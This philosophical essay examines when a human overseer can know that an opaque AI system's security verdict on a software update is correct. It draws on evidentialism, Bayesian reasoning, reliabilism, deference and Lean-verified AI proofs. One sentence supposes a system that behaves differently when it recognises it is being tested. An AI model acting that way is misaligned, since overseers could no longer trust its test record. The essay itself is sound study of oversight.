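Part of the dispute is about the word "transmission". *What is Transmission?* (Greco 2015) describes an ordinary sense in which a speaker transmits knowledge when she knows something, testifies to it, and the hearer comes to know it by believing her. In that sense the speaker must know by definition, but it doesn't follow that all learning from testimony is transmission. Greco complains in *The Transmission of Knowledge* that many authors assume it is, and that this assumption distorts their theories. Without it, philosophers can allow that some testimony transmits knowledge and some generates it.

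Greco's abstract in UC Irvine's programme proposes four models of how people come to know things from generative AI. It doesn't define them, but their names suggest how they differ and what each would require.

| Model | Who or what does the knowing | Must the system know? |
|---|---|---|
| External instrument | The user, who reads the output as she would a gauge | No |
| Artificial agent | The user, who learns from the system as from a speaker | Yes, if it transmits knowledge; no, if it can generate it |
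| Extended agent | The user and the system as a single thinker | No |
| Group agent | A group that includes people and the system | No, though the group may have to |

The external instrument model fits an overseer who relies on a system's good track record well. The extended agent model suits someone who works through a system so closely that it becomes part of her own thinking, much as her visual cortex helps her see without knowing anything itself. It fits the overseer badly, because she receives a finished sentence and has to decide whether to accept it. The group agent model might suit a company whose testers, engineers and system together establish things that no member knows alone. But if the rest of the group has done nothing to check this update, it is hard to see how the system's membership makes its output group knowledge.

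The artificial agent model is the only one on which the system itself might have to know what it says. Greco treats the transmission of knowledge as cooperation between speaker and hearer, in which the hearer's true belief is due to their combined competence. A system would then have to do the part of a speaker who knows. He suggests that different models may suit different technologies, which seems right. If Iizuka is right that a system can be an instrument for one person and a testifier for another, the same system may also need different models for different users.

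### Evidence without knowledge

Stella, Bertha and Persia all lack knowledge, but each has been in contact with good evidence. Stella has read the textbooks, Persia has seen the badger, and something in Bertha's response to the deer is accurate enough to produce the right word every time. Their statements also depend on that evidence. If Stella had made up her lesson and happened to get it right, nobody would think her pupils had learned anything about evolution.

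So a source might contribute evidence to a hearer's belief without knowing the conclusion. Some transmission theorists have similarly retreated from knowledge to justification. Peet and Pitcovski report in *Lost in Transmission* that Stephen Wright considers Lackey's cases compatible with speakers transmitting their justification. This may explain Stella's case, since she has good grounds for the claim she refuses to believe. If Lackey is right that the doctor's warning removes Persia's justification, Persia has none to transmit, but she still has evidence to contribute because she saw the badger.

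Peet and Pitcovski think that testimony doesn't transmit justification either. In their example, a patient has one of two conditions. One is cured by amputating an arm, the other by amputating a leg, and without treatment he will lose all four limbs. A doctor tells him that it is the arm. A second doctor is free in the next room, and it would be irrational for him not to ask her. Suppose that the first doctor has studied the case for a year, that all her evidence points the same way, and that the patient's father, a mob boss, will kill any doctor who recommends the wrong treatment. Her evidence is so strong that she can reasonably make the diagnosis without a second opinion, even with her life at stake. If the patient had acquired her justification, he could reasonably go straight to surgery. But he knows nothing about her year of work, so he should still ask the second doctor.

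The argument works against the claim that a hearer's belief is as well supported as the speaker's. Extended evidentialism is the weaker view that evidence only the source has can add some support, but its defenders would have to explain how much. Peet and Pitcovski demand the same of anyone who says that only part of a speaker's justification passes to the hearer. If an overseer could run a second, independent checker for a few dollars, she shouldn't skip it just because the first system might have excellent evidence that she can't see.

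According to extended evidentialism, the system needn't know that the update is clean, and perhaps needn't believe it. It must possess evidence that the update is clean, and its statement must depend on that evidence. This may be a much weaker condition than knowledge, depending on what possessing evidence involves. If a source must know its evidence to possess it, the system would have to know what the lines of code contain, and a system without beliefs would fail the condition. If a less demanding relation is enough, such as taking in the code and using it to reach the right answer, a system could have evidence to offer without knowing anything.

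## Knowledge that rests on the overseer's own evidence about the system

On the ordinary evidentialist account, the overseer's own evidence determines whether she is justified in believing that the update has no security fault. Her evidence includes the system's report, its track record and whatever she knows about the tests, but not evidence that only the system has.

Feldman and Conee (1985) hold in *Evidentialism* that an attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. For example, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in the world is even or odd, so we should suspend judgment about which it is.

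A person's evidence can include evidence about her sources. Feldman and Conee discuss Laurence BonJour's case of a reliable clairvoyant who comes to believe that the President is in New York but has no evidence of being clairvoyant. They think nothing supports this belief. Ordinary eyesight is different, partly because people have what Feldman and Conee call collateral evidence. When someone seems to see a book, there usually is one, and other people have confirmed this since she was a child. An overseer with a newly installed system is in the clairvoyant's position until a track record gives her collateral evidence.

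They also have a stricter notion, well-foundedness. To be well-founded, a justified belief must fit the evidence the person bases it on, and it must also fit any larger body of evidence she has.

On this account, a belief can be justified even if the person failed to gather evidence against it. Feldman and Conee consider a physicist who is so busy admiring his own talk that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. They say that if he was justified in believing his theory before the talk, he still is, because his evidence hasn't changed. An overseer who never asks for the results of the failed tests could be justified in the same way, which is uncomfortable because her job is to check. Feldman and Conee can reply that we may criticise how she inquires without denying that her belief fits her evidence. And if she knows that there were failed tests, that fact is already part of her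 evidence.

### How far one report should move her

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes "fits the evidence" more precise. Suppose that 2% of updates are faulty, and that the system reports "no fault" for 99% of sound updates and 10% of faulty ones. Out of 10,000 updates, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound, and the system's reports divide them as follows.

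| | Report: "no fault" | Report: "fault" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound updates | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Faulty updates | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,722 | 278 | 10,000 |

If the overseer sees "no fault", her update is one of 9,722, of which 20 are faulty. That is about 0.2%. If she sees "fault", her update is one of 278, of which 180 are faulty, or about 65%. The theorem gives the same answers without counting:

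P(fault | report) = P(report | fault) × P(fault) / [P(report | fault) × P(fault) + P(report | sound) × P(sound)]

After "no fault", the probability of a fault is 0.10 × 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.98), which is 0.002 / 0.9722, or about 0.2%. After "fault", it is 0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98), which is 0.018 / 0.0278, or about 65%.

An alarm from the system is much stronger evidence than a "no fault" report. The system is 90 times as likely to raise an alarm over a faulty update as over a sound one (90% against 1%), but only about ten times as likely to report "no fault" for a sound update as for a faulty one (99% against 10%). An alarm still leaves the overseer less certain, because faults are rare. Before the system reports, the odds are 49 to 1 that the update is sound. A "no fault" report raises those odds to about 485 to 1, while an alarm changes them to about 1.8 to 1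 in favour of a fault.

So an alarm supports the belief that the update is probably faulty, which is a good reason to have someone look at it. It doesn't support believing outright that the update is faulty, since about 35% of alarms are false. A "no fault" report can support a much more confident belief, but most of that confidence comes from the rarity of faults. A program that printed "no fault" every time would be correct on about 98% of updates, and the real system is correct on about 98.8%. If a vendor advertises "98% accuracy", the overseer learns almost nothing about whether the system can find faults.

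She needs to know how often the system catches faulty updates, which is harder to find out. If independent teams check 300 updates, only about six will be faulty, and a system that misses one faulty update in three still has a 9% chance of catching all six. She also needs a good estimate of how common faults are. If she learns that this update comes from a supplier whose updates are faulty 20% of the time, the same "no fault" report leaves a 2.5% chance of a fault, about twelve times as high as before.

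### When the checked cases are the easy ones

All of these figures have to come from checked updates, but the overseer needs the system for updates that are impractical to check. The two groups probably differ, because testers will have preferred short updates and faults they already knew how to find. An update of 500,000 lines gives the programmers more chances to make mistakes and the system more chances to miss them. Suppose 20% of such updates are faulty and the system misses half of the faulty ones. A "no fault" report then leaves an 11% chance of a fault. An overseer who relied on the checked cases would put the chance at 0.2%, and nothing on her screen would reveal the error.

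Evidentialists have a reply that defends their theory but does less to protect her from error. If she knows that the testers chose short updates, her evidence includes that fact and no longer supports great confidence about a long update. If she has no reason to suspect a difference, she is justified in relying on the record even though it misleads her.

More usefully, she can get better evidence. Her company could pick a few long updates at random and pay people to review them. At a minute a line, thirty reviewers would need about seven weeks for one update, which is expensive but possible now and then. Testers can also plant faults in long updates and count how many the system finds, though planted faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones. Her company may also learn of a missed fault when attackers break in through an update that the system had cleared. If the system's miss rate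 is the same at 1,000 lines as at 50,000, she has some reason to think it will be the same at 500,000.

The overseer still has to reason from checked cases to unchecked ones, as does everyone who learns from experience. A doctor does this when she gives an old drug to a new patient, but she knows enough physiology to say that the patient's eye colour won't matter and that his kidneys might. The overseer of an opaque system doesn't know which features of an update affect its reports, so she can't easily say which differences matter. If the system behaved differently when it recognised a test, its record would be even weaker evidence.

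### Whether the verdict should replace her own reasons

If the system's record is much better than the overseer's, perhaps she should stop weighing the matter herself. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view "AI Preemptionism". On this view, when a system is a recognised authority, its verdict should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim rather than be added to them. A recognised authority is, roughly, a system much better placed than the user to reach the truth in some field.

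The argument for it comes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who wrote about human authorities. If the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment tends to make you wrong more often. Suppose the system judges 95% of updates correctly and the overseer's hunches are correct for 70%. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she will be right only 70% of the time.

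Lange has three objections. First, even a very good system can leave out something the user knows, and because the system is both successful and opaque, she is likely to assume that it has taken her reasons into account. Second, AI systems can shape what people see and believe, so users may not notice when a source has gone wrong, particularly as the systems give answers without any sign of hesitation or doubt. This is less true of current chatbots, which often express doubts, though it is hard to know how reliable those doubts are. Third, a user who gives up her own reasons may get no others to replace them. For example, a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features counted most does not understand the case.

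Lange therefore thinks that the user should treat the verdict as a weighty reason, but one among others. The user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances. For the overseer, these would be that nobody has validated the system on updates like this one, that it has shown bias or recurring errors, that a comparably reliable expert or system disagrees, and that she has evidence it plausibly didn't consider. Lange says that this policy keeps experts in practice and explains when it is reasonable to distrust a system. It also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice when one of the four circumstances arises.

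Bayes' theorem supports Lange on the main point. Suppose that, after a "no fault" report, the overseer hears that attackers have broken into a machine running the update. If such news is a hundred times as likely when the update is faulty as when it is sound, the chance of a fault rises from 0.2% to about 17%. Had the system's verdict replaced all her other reasons, her estimate would have stayed at 0.2%. But the theorem also supports part of the track-record argument. If she feels uneasy about sound updates as often as about faulty ones, her unease should not change her estimate. People are bad at telling informative reasons like the break-in from uninformative ones like the unease, so an overseer who knows this about herself may do better by deferring nearly always. Lange's own policy is close to this, since the user defers regardless of her other reasons unless one of the four circumstances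 arises.

The fourth circumstance is hard to recognise when the system is opaque. Suppose the overseer knows that a careless programmer wrote the update. She should add this to the system's report only if the report doesn't already reflect it, and she may be unable to tell whether the system took the programmer's name into account. Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet the requirements for being an authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

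### Long odds and knowledge

Now suppose that the checked cases are representative and that the overseer has weighed everything properly. She is 99.8% confident that the update is clean, and it is. Does she know it?

Someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets, and she hasn't yet heard the result of the draw. The chance that her ticket lost is 99.9999%, much higher than the overseer's figure. Yet most people would hesitate to say that she *knows* it lost, and she would be foolish to throw it away before checking. Her neighbour reads last night's football score in a newspaper that misprints one score in ten thousand. He seems to know the score, although his chance of being wrong is a hundred times hers. So a high probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, and a higher one doesn't seem to be what the ticket holder lacks.

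Beliefs based on odds also conflict when combined. Anyone who believes of each ticket that it lost, because the odds against it are so high, is committed to believing that all of them lost, even though she knows that one won. The overseer has a milder version of this problem. If she approves 1,000 updates, each with a 0.2% chance of a fault, she should expect about two to be faulty, and the chance that all are clean is about 13%. So although she believes of each update that it is clean, she should also believe that at least one is faulty.

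Some philosophers say that the ticket holder does know, and that saying so only sounds odd while people are thinking about the chance of winning. On that view, the overseer would have knowledge too. But if people can know such things about single tickets, these philosophers need to explain why someone can't combine what they know about each ticket and so know that nobody won.

I think a better reply is to look at whether the evidence depends on the facts.

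The ticket holder's odds would have been the same if her ticket had won, whereas the newspaper would have printed a different score if the match had gone differently. The overseer's evidence is partly like the newspaper's report, because the system would probably have reported a fault if the update had contained one. But most of her confidence comes from the rarity of faults, and she would have it whatever the code contained. At a company where one update in 500 is faulty, an overseer could be 99.8% confident without running the system, and it would be strange to say that she knew the update was clean.

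Another reply holds that evidence gives knowledge only if its being misleading would call for an explanation. If the newspaper printed the wrong score, somebody must have made a mistake, whereas nothing need have gone wrong for the ticket to win, since some ticket had to. The overseer's evidence does badly by this standard, because her system routinely misses 10% of faulty updates and one more miss would surprise nobody. She would be better placed if the developers had found and removed the particular causes of past misses. Extended evidentialists would say that the system's own evidence about the code provides what hers lacks.

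An ordinary evidentialist could also accept that the overseer doesn't know. Feldman and Conee's principle is about justification, and the lottery doesn't show that the ticket holder is wrong to be extremely confident. If a fault would do limited damage, 99.8% may be enough for the overseer to approve the update, but she may need more if it would expose millions of passwords, whether or not she knows.

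### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians met both difficulties in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced proofs faster than people could read them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines getting a letter from a stranger that supposedly contains a proof. Checking it would take hours of careful study. But if the stranger had written the proof in a suitable computer language, such as Lean, a program called a proof assistant could check the logic.

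On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. A specialist can check the other results by working through the manuscripts, but anyone else who believes them is taking the model's word for them.

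OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate could be higher because this figure covers only the errors that somebody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

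The collection is also a selected sample. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Older results don't help much, because they come from an earlier model and cover only ten problems. OpenAI tried that model on the First Proof challenge in February. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct, and that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

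The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is a very different case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, on four grounds:

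- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), Sutherland checked the main theorems himself and found that they rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This means that nobody had added an extra assumption.

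Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis on this basis needs to know hardly anything about Claude. The checkers examine the proof and not its source, so this proof would have passed even if Claude's proofs were usually wrong, and it doesn't matter whether Claude's past problems were like this one. The lottery problem is also less troubling. If the proof were wrong, several independently written programs would have accepted the same bad proof, or the experts would have misread a definition they had examined closely, and either would need explaining. An error in one of the unformalized manuscripts would not, since OpenAI allows that some may have flaws. So a person who can't follow either proof can plausibly know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but should believe only that a given unformalized result is probably true. Unless she runs the checkers herself, her evidence in the Riemann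 case is still mostly the word of other people, but many people have run them and anyone else can.

A Lean check proves only the exact statement entered, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out. This matters for OpenAI's other large claim, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September with a Lean version, gives a proof that it doesn't always do so. In that proof an outside force drives the fluid, which the Clay Institute's rules allow, but the proof leaves open what happens without such a force. Anyone who heard that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" and concluded that a flow can stop being smooth without an outside force would believe something that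 OpenAI's proof doesn't show. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed a proof of the version without an outside force on 20 November, but they hadn't released the data needed to check a key step.

OpenAI's proof has wide but unofficial acceptance. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute calls its judging process "deliberately unhurried" and considers a solution for the prize only after two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe that the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learnt very little from it. If they are right, they know that the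 result is true but don't yet understand why.

Programmers can prove in Lean that code meets an exact specification. To get a proof that her update contains no security fault, the overseer would first need someone to write an exact specification of everything an attacker must not be able to do. Mathematicians, by contrast, already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states. She could ask for proofs of narrower claims, such as that no outside input reaches the password store without passing a certain check. For everything else, her evidence is the track record and what she knows about the tests.

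## Knowledge that rests on reliability

Reliabilists think the overseer may not need a track record. In a simple version of their view, which Pedersen and Bjerring set out in *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know*, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed or sustains her belief. A process is reliable, roughly, if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The person needs no evidence that the process is reliable.

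Suppose two overseers install the system, and neither has seen any test results. One has a working copy, but a bad download damaged the other's, which now misses most faults. Both read the same sentence saying that their update is clean, and both correctly believe it. An evidentialist has to treat them alike, but a reliabilist can say that only the first knows her update is clean. She can't explain why her belief is well supported, but neither can a toddler who sees that the cat is on the bed, and he surely knows that it is.

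It matters which of the two women knows, even though both are right today. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Likewise, the first overseer can expect to be right about the next update.

The program that prints "no fault" every time is a problem for the simple version. It is right about 98% of updates, so an overseer who believed it would be using a reliable process. On that version, she would know that her update was clean even though the program never opened the file. To avoid this, reliabilists can look beyond actual results. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) treats reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, if and when they occur. If that range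 includes plenty of faulty updates, the program isn't reliable, but someone then has to say which range is appropriate.

### Signs that a system is reliable

An overseer may not need to know that her system is reliable, but her company will want to find out before it buys one. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed "computational reliabilism" for opaque computer simulations. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They list four sources of reliability:

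- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used;
- expert knowledge.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the regional one put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher. The overseer could similarly run a second system, built differently, on her update. Agreement between the two systems would mean less if they had learnt from the same code, since they might then miss the same faults.

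Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and sorted what he calls "reliability indicators" into three types. None of them requires anyone to follow how the system reached a particular output.

| Type of indicator | What it includes | What it could mean for the overseer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation, error rates, handling of data, choice of design | It finds most of the faults in long updates whose faults the testers know |
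| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge and accepted theory built into the system | Security engineers helped to decide what counts as a fault |
| Social construction of reliability | Testing, replication and debate by the wider community | Outside teams repeat the tests and publish the failures |

Durán thinks that accuracy alone isn't enough to justify believing a system's output. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that its output would justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, since the network has no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

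This is a surprising claim for a reliabilist, because if the network were right about 95% of new faces, its lack of a theory shouldn't matter. A better reason for rejecting the network is that the pattern it found may be a feature of the photos rather than the people. Image classifiers do make this kind of mistake. One distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos. Understood this way, his indicators help to tell whether good test results will carry over to new cases.

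It also matters whether the overseer must know about the indicators herself. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher can know something by relying on a simulation without first showing that it is reliable, but that she must give reasons if she claims that a particular way of checking it is reliable. They add this requirement because ordinary reliabilism doesn't explain why scientists work so hard to check their methods. If the overseer's belief is justified only when she has such reasons, her justification again depends on her own evidence. If it is enough that the developers' work made the system reliable, she may gain knowledge from the system without ever having heard of that work.

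A purer reliabilist can treat her confidence in the system the same way as her belief about the update. According to *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if and only if a reliable method of assessment caused it. She would then need a reliable method of assessing systems, but not evidence that the method was reliable.

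The overseer's own part in the process can matter too. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, assess the person and the system together, over many uses. They count it as one sign of a reliable joint process if the pair has made fewer errors than either would have made alone. It is a weak sign by itself, since two poor judges can do better together than alone and still be unreliable. If the overseer accepts every report, the pair is exactly as accurate as the system.

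### Faces and voices in court

Forensic experts use AI systems to compare faces and voices. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues argue in *From understanding to justifying* (2024) that the experts can be justified in believing the results even though they can't explain how the systems reach them. The results are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the observed similarity would be if the two images or recordings came from one person than if they came from two.

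In a face comparison, for example, the system gives two images a similarity score. The expert collects other pairs of images with similar lighting, angle and resolution, some showing the same person and some showing different people. Suppose 20% of the same-person pairs get about this score, but only 0.2% of the different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio is then 100. As with the alarms from the overseer's system, the odds that the man on the security camera is the suspect also depend on the other evidence.

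Durán and colleagues find all three types of indicator here. Experts validate the system in general, in forensic use and under the conditions of the particular case. Everyone knows that faces and voices carry information about identity. There is an emerging scientific consensus on the methods, which trained and certified practitioners apply. Durán and colleagues expect expert witnesses to rely more on the technical indicators, and judges and juries to rely more on the social ones when deciding whether to believe the expert.

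The overseer is usually worse placed than these experts. If the suspect's call came over a noisy line, an expert can collect other noisy calls from known speakers. It is much harder to collect 500,000-line updates whose faults somebody already knows.

### Counting what happens inside the source

Reliabilists have traditionally assessed only the hearer's side of testimony. Suppose two overseers each ask a colleague about an update. One colleague studies it for a month, and the other glances at it. Both colleagues say it is clean, and the overseers are equally careful about whom they believe. If only the overseers' own thinking counts, their beliefs seem equally justified.

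The philosopher Sanford Goldberg disagrees, arguing in *Relying on Others* (2010) that the process to be assessed also includes the thinking that produced the testimony. Gerken's *Critical study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* identifies this "extendedness hypothesis" as the book's central claim. On this view, called "extended reliabilism" here, the process behind the first overseer's belief includes a month of careful study, and the process behind the second's includes a glance over lunch.

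This view would suit the overseer of an AI system well, but Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, rejects it for beliefs that come from mere mechanisms such as clocks. He argues that his case for testimony relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for such mechanisms. So anyone who wants to extend the view to AI has to show that the system is more like a colleague than a clock. Unlike a clock, the system takes in what the question is about, and its answer can depend on what it takes in. But Goldberg's view covers only *cognitive* processing, and it is disputed whether an AI system does any. Freiman, who thinks conversational AI is neither a testifier nor an instrument, would probably call the choice between colleague and clock a false one.

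The choice makes little difference when the system is bad. Even if the system is only an instrument, an overseer who relies on it will often be wrong, and any reliabilist can count that against her. The choice matters when a good system does badly on one occasion, as when the storage mix-up feeds it last month's code. If the process is just "believing this system", it is as reliable as ever, and she seems to know. If the process includes what happened inside the system this time, it includes reading the wrong code, and an extended reliabilist can deny that she knows.

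### When the system becomes part of the user

Extended reliabilism leaves the colleague's mind and the overseer's mind separate. Extended cognition is the more radical idea that a device can become part of the user's own thinking. In the best-known example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he has written the address of a museum. They argue that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Strictly, this example concerns the "extended mind", the view that beliefs themselves can be partly outside the head. Someone could accept extended cognition but hold that the resulting beliefs are all in the user's head.

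Combined with reliabilism, the extended mind thesis makes a lot of knowledge very easy to acquire. Pedersen and Bjerring imagine Lone, who copies facts from reliable websites into a document on her laptop. She accepts each one as she copies it, consults the document often and automatically believes what she finds there. After she spends ten minutes copying a list of the world's capitals, she believes every item on it by Clark and Chalmers's standards and knows every true one by reliabilist standards. If people didn't have to accept each item first, anyone with a phone and a trusted online encyclopedia might know nearly everything in it.

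In *Extended knowledge overextended?*, Pedersen and Bjerring suggest that there are two kinds of belief and knowledge, extended and ordinary, rather than concluding that the extended mind is a mistake. They discuss the worry about "cognitive bloat", which they credit to Åsa Wikforss and Katalin Farkas. Farkas's example is a woman who downloads a 37-volume history of Europe and, it seems, instantly becomes an expert. Pedersen and Bjerring doubt that defenders of the extended mind can avoid such results, especially once people have computers in their brains, but leave open whether that is a problem.

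An overseer who automatically believed whatever her system reported might count as knowing the contents of a thousand reports she had never opened, but she would no longer be overseeing anything.

### The clairvoyant

BonJour describes a clairvoyant who has no evidence of his own power but forms a true belief about where the President is through a reliable process. According to the simple version of reliabilism, he knows where the President is. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational and therefore can't be knowledge. If BonJour is right, an overseer who believes what a highly reliable but untested AI system says doesn't know it either.

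Some reliabilists may accept that the clairvoyant knows and say that BonJour confuses knowing with being reasonable. Goldman instead added a condition, roughly that a belief isn't justified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led him to give it up. If the clairvoyant had stopped to think, he could have noticed that he had no reason to believe in clairvoyance and given up the belief it produced.

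This condition makes reliabilism more sensible but much less helpful to the overseer. She knows that new software often has bugs and that AI systems make mistakes. If she thought about it, she would doubt an untested system, so her belief isn't justified even if the system is excellent. To answer that doubt, she needs evidence, most obviously a track record, that this system is better than most. So for adults who know something about computers, reliabilism with Goldman's condition and ordinary evidentialism will often have the same implications for new systems.

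A different reply requires the user to be able to notice when the system fails. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, describe Saira, who is blind and uses an earpiece that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices the earpiece and is simply aware of doors and tables. One day it is silent while she stands in front of her own kitchen table. She knows the table is there, so she realises the device has failed. Naeem and Hauser say that a person uses such a device responsibly if she is in a position to become aware of failures like this. BonJour's clairvoyant seems to have no similar way to notice if his power fails.

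Unlike Saira, the overseer can't see when the system has missed a fault, and Naeem and Hauser admit that rare or subtle failures are hard to notice even for Saira. But if the overseer's company kept planting faults in updates and warned her whenever the system missed one, she could notice when the system got worse.

### Which process?

The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, and it may count as more reliable under one description than under another. Conee and Feldman have pressed this "generality problem" against reliabilism for decades. Suppose the overseer's system also answers questions about other subjects, and 94% of those answers are right. Its "no fault" reports could then belong to any of these groups. The figures for updates come from the earlier examples.

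| How the process is described | Share of the resulting beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Believing this system about anything | 94% |
| Believing its "no fault" reports on updates | 99.8% |
| Believing its "no fault" reports on updates of 500,000 lines | 89% |
| Believing its "no fault" report on this exact update | 100% if the update is clean, 0% if it isn't |

All four descriptions are correct. The last one is useless, because it would make every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. But reliabilists need a reason to choose among the others, since 99.8% may be enough for knowledge and 89% probably isn't.

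The same difficulty arises in practice. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for diagnosing and treating cancer, did well in the United States, although reporters found that many claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. A doctor in Copenhagen should clearly consider how well it does in Denmark. It is less clear whether she should judge it only on cases from her own hospital, or only on women over 60 with the same tumour as her patient.

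Forensic experts deal with this by matching the conditions that affect performance. They match noise, for example, because it changes how well a system compares voices, but presumably not the day of the week. A reliabilist could adopt the same rule and narrow the description as long as doing so changes the error rate. The rule needs a limit, though, because "updates containing a fault that this system misses" also has a very different error rate, and that description returns us to the last row of the table. It is also easy to overlook a condition that matters when a system is opaque, and Durán and colleagues warn that an expert who does so may calculate a ratio that is too high or too low.

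Reliabilists can fairly reply that evidentialists also have to choose a group of cases, since a track record is always a record of certain cases. But an evidentialist's choice can depend on what the overseer knows, whereas a reliabilist needs one description to be right whatever she knows. Comesaña, who gave the Halloween example, has suggested including the believer's evidence in the description, so that the process would be something like "believing that an update is clean because this system reported no fault and has a good record". That helps, but it also brings reliabilism closer to evidentialism, the view it was meant to replace.

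### Frequency and evidence

Extended reliabilism and extended evidentialism both allow what happens inside the system to support the overseer's belief. An extended reliabilist asks how often the whole process, from the system's reading of the code to the overseer's acceptance of the report, leads to a true belief. An extended evidentialist asks what evidence the system has about this particular update, and how well that evidence supports the claim that there is no fault.

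In an example from Duncan Pritchard, Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer whose needle moves at random, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so Temp is always right. In a parallel case, the overseer's system prints "no fault" without reading anything, and a colleague quietly repairs every faulty update before it reaches her. Her beliefs are nearly always true. If the colleague's repairs count as part of the process that produces them, that process is very reliable, even though the system has no evidence about any update and so cannot contribute any.

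A system with a poor record can also have excellent evidence in a particular case. Suppose a system usually skims updates and is often wrong, but this time it follows every outside input through the code and finds that none can do any harm. An extended evidentialist can count that evidence in the overseer's favour. An extended reliabilist can do so only if the relevant process is "believing this system when it has followed every input" rather than just "believing this system", so the reliabilist needs a solution to the generality problem.

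## What extended evidentialism claims

Suppose the update has 340 places where outside data can enter the program. The system has traced the data from each one and found that none of it can do harm. The overseer sees only the sentence "this update contains no security fault." According to extended evidentialists, if she believes the sentence because the system stated it, the system's findings can help support her belief.

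To put the view more exactly, let *p* be a claim, here that the update contains no security fault, and let *e* be some evidence. A hearer knows *p* on a source's word if *p* is true and five conditions hold:

1. The source possesses *e*.
2. *e* supports *p* well enough for knowledge.
3. The source states *p* because of *e*.
4. The hearer believes *p* because the source stated it.
5. The hearer has no undefeated defeater.

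This is only one way of knowing. An engineer with the time and skill to read all 500,000 lines might know that the update is clean without a report from any system.

A defender of the view must add that the hearer knows *p* partly *because of* *e*. Otherwise a reliabilist could accept the whole list and say that hearers get knowledge from sources with good evidence only because such sources are usually right.

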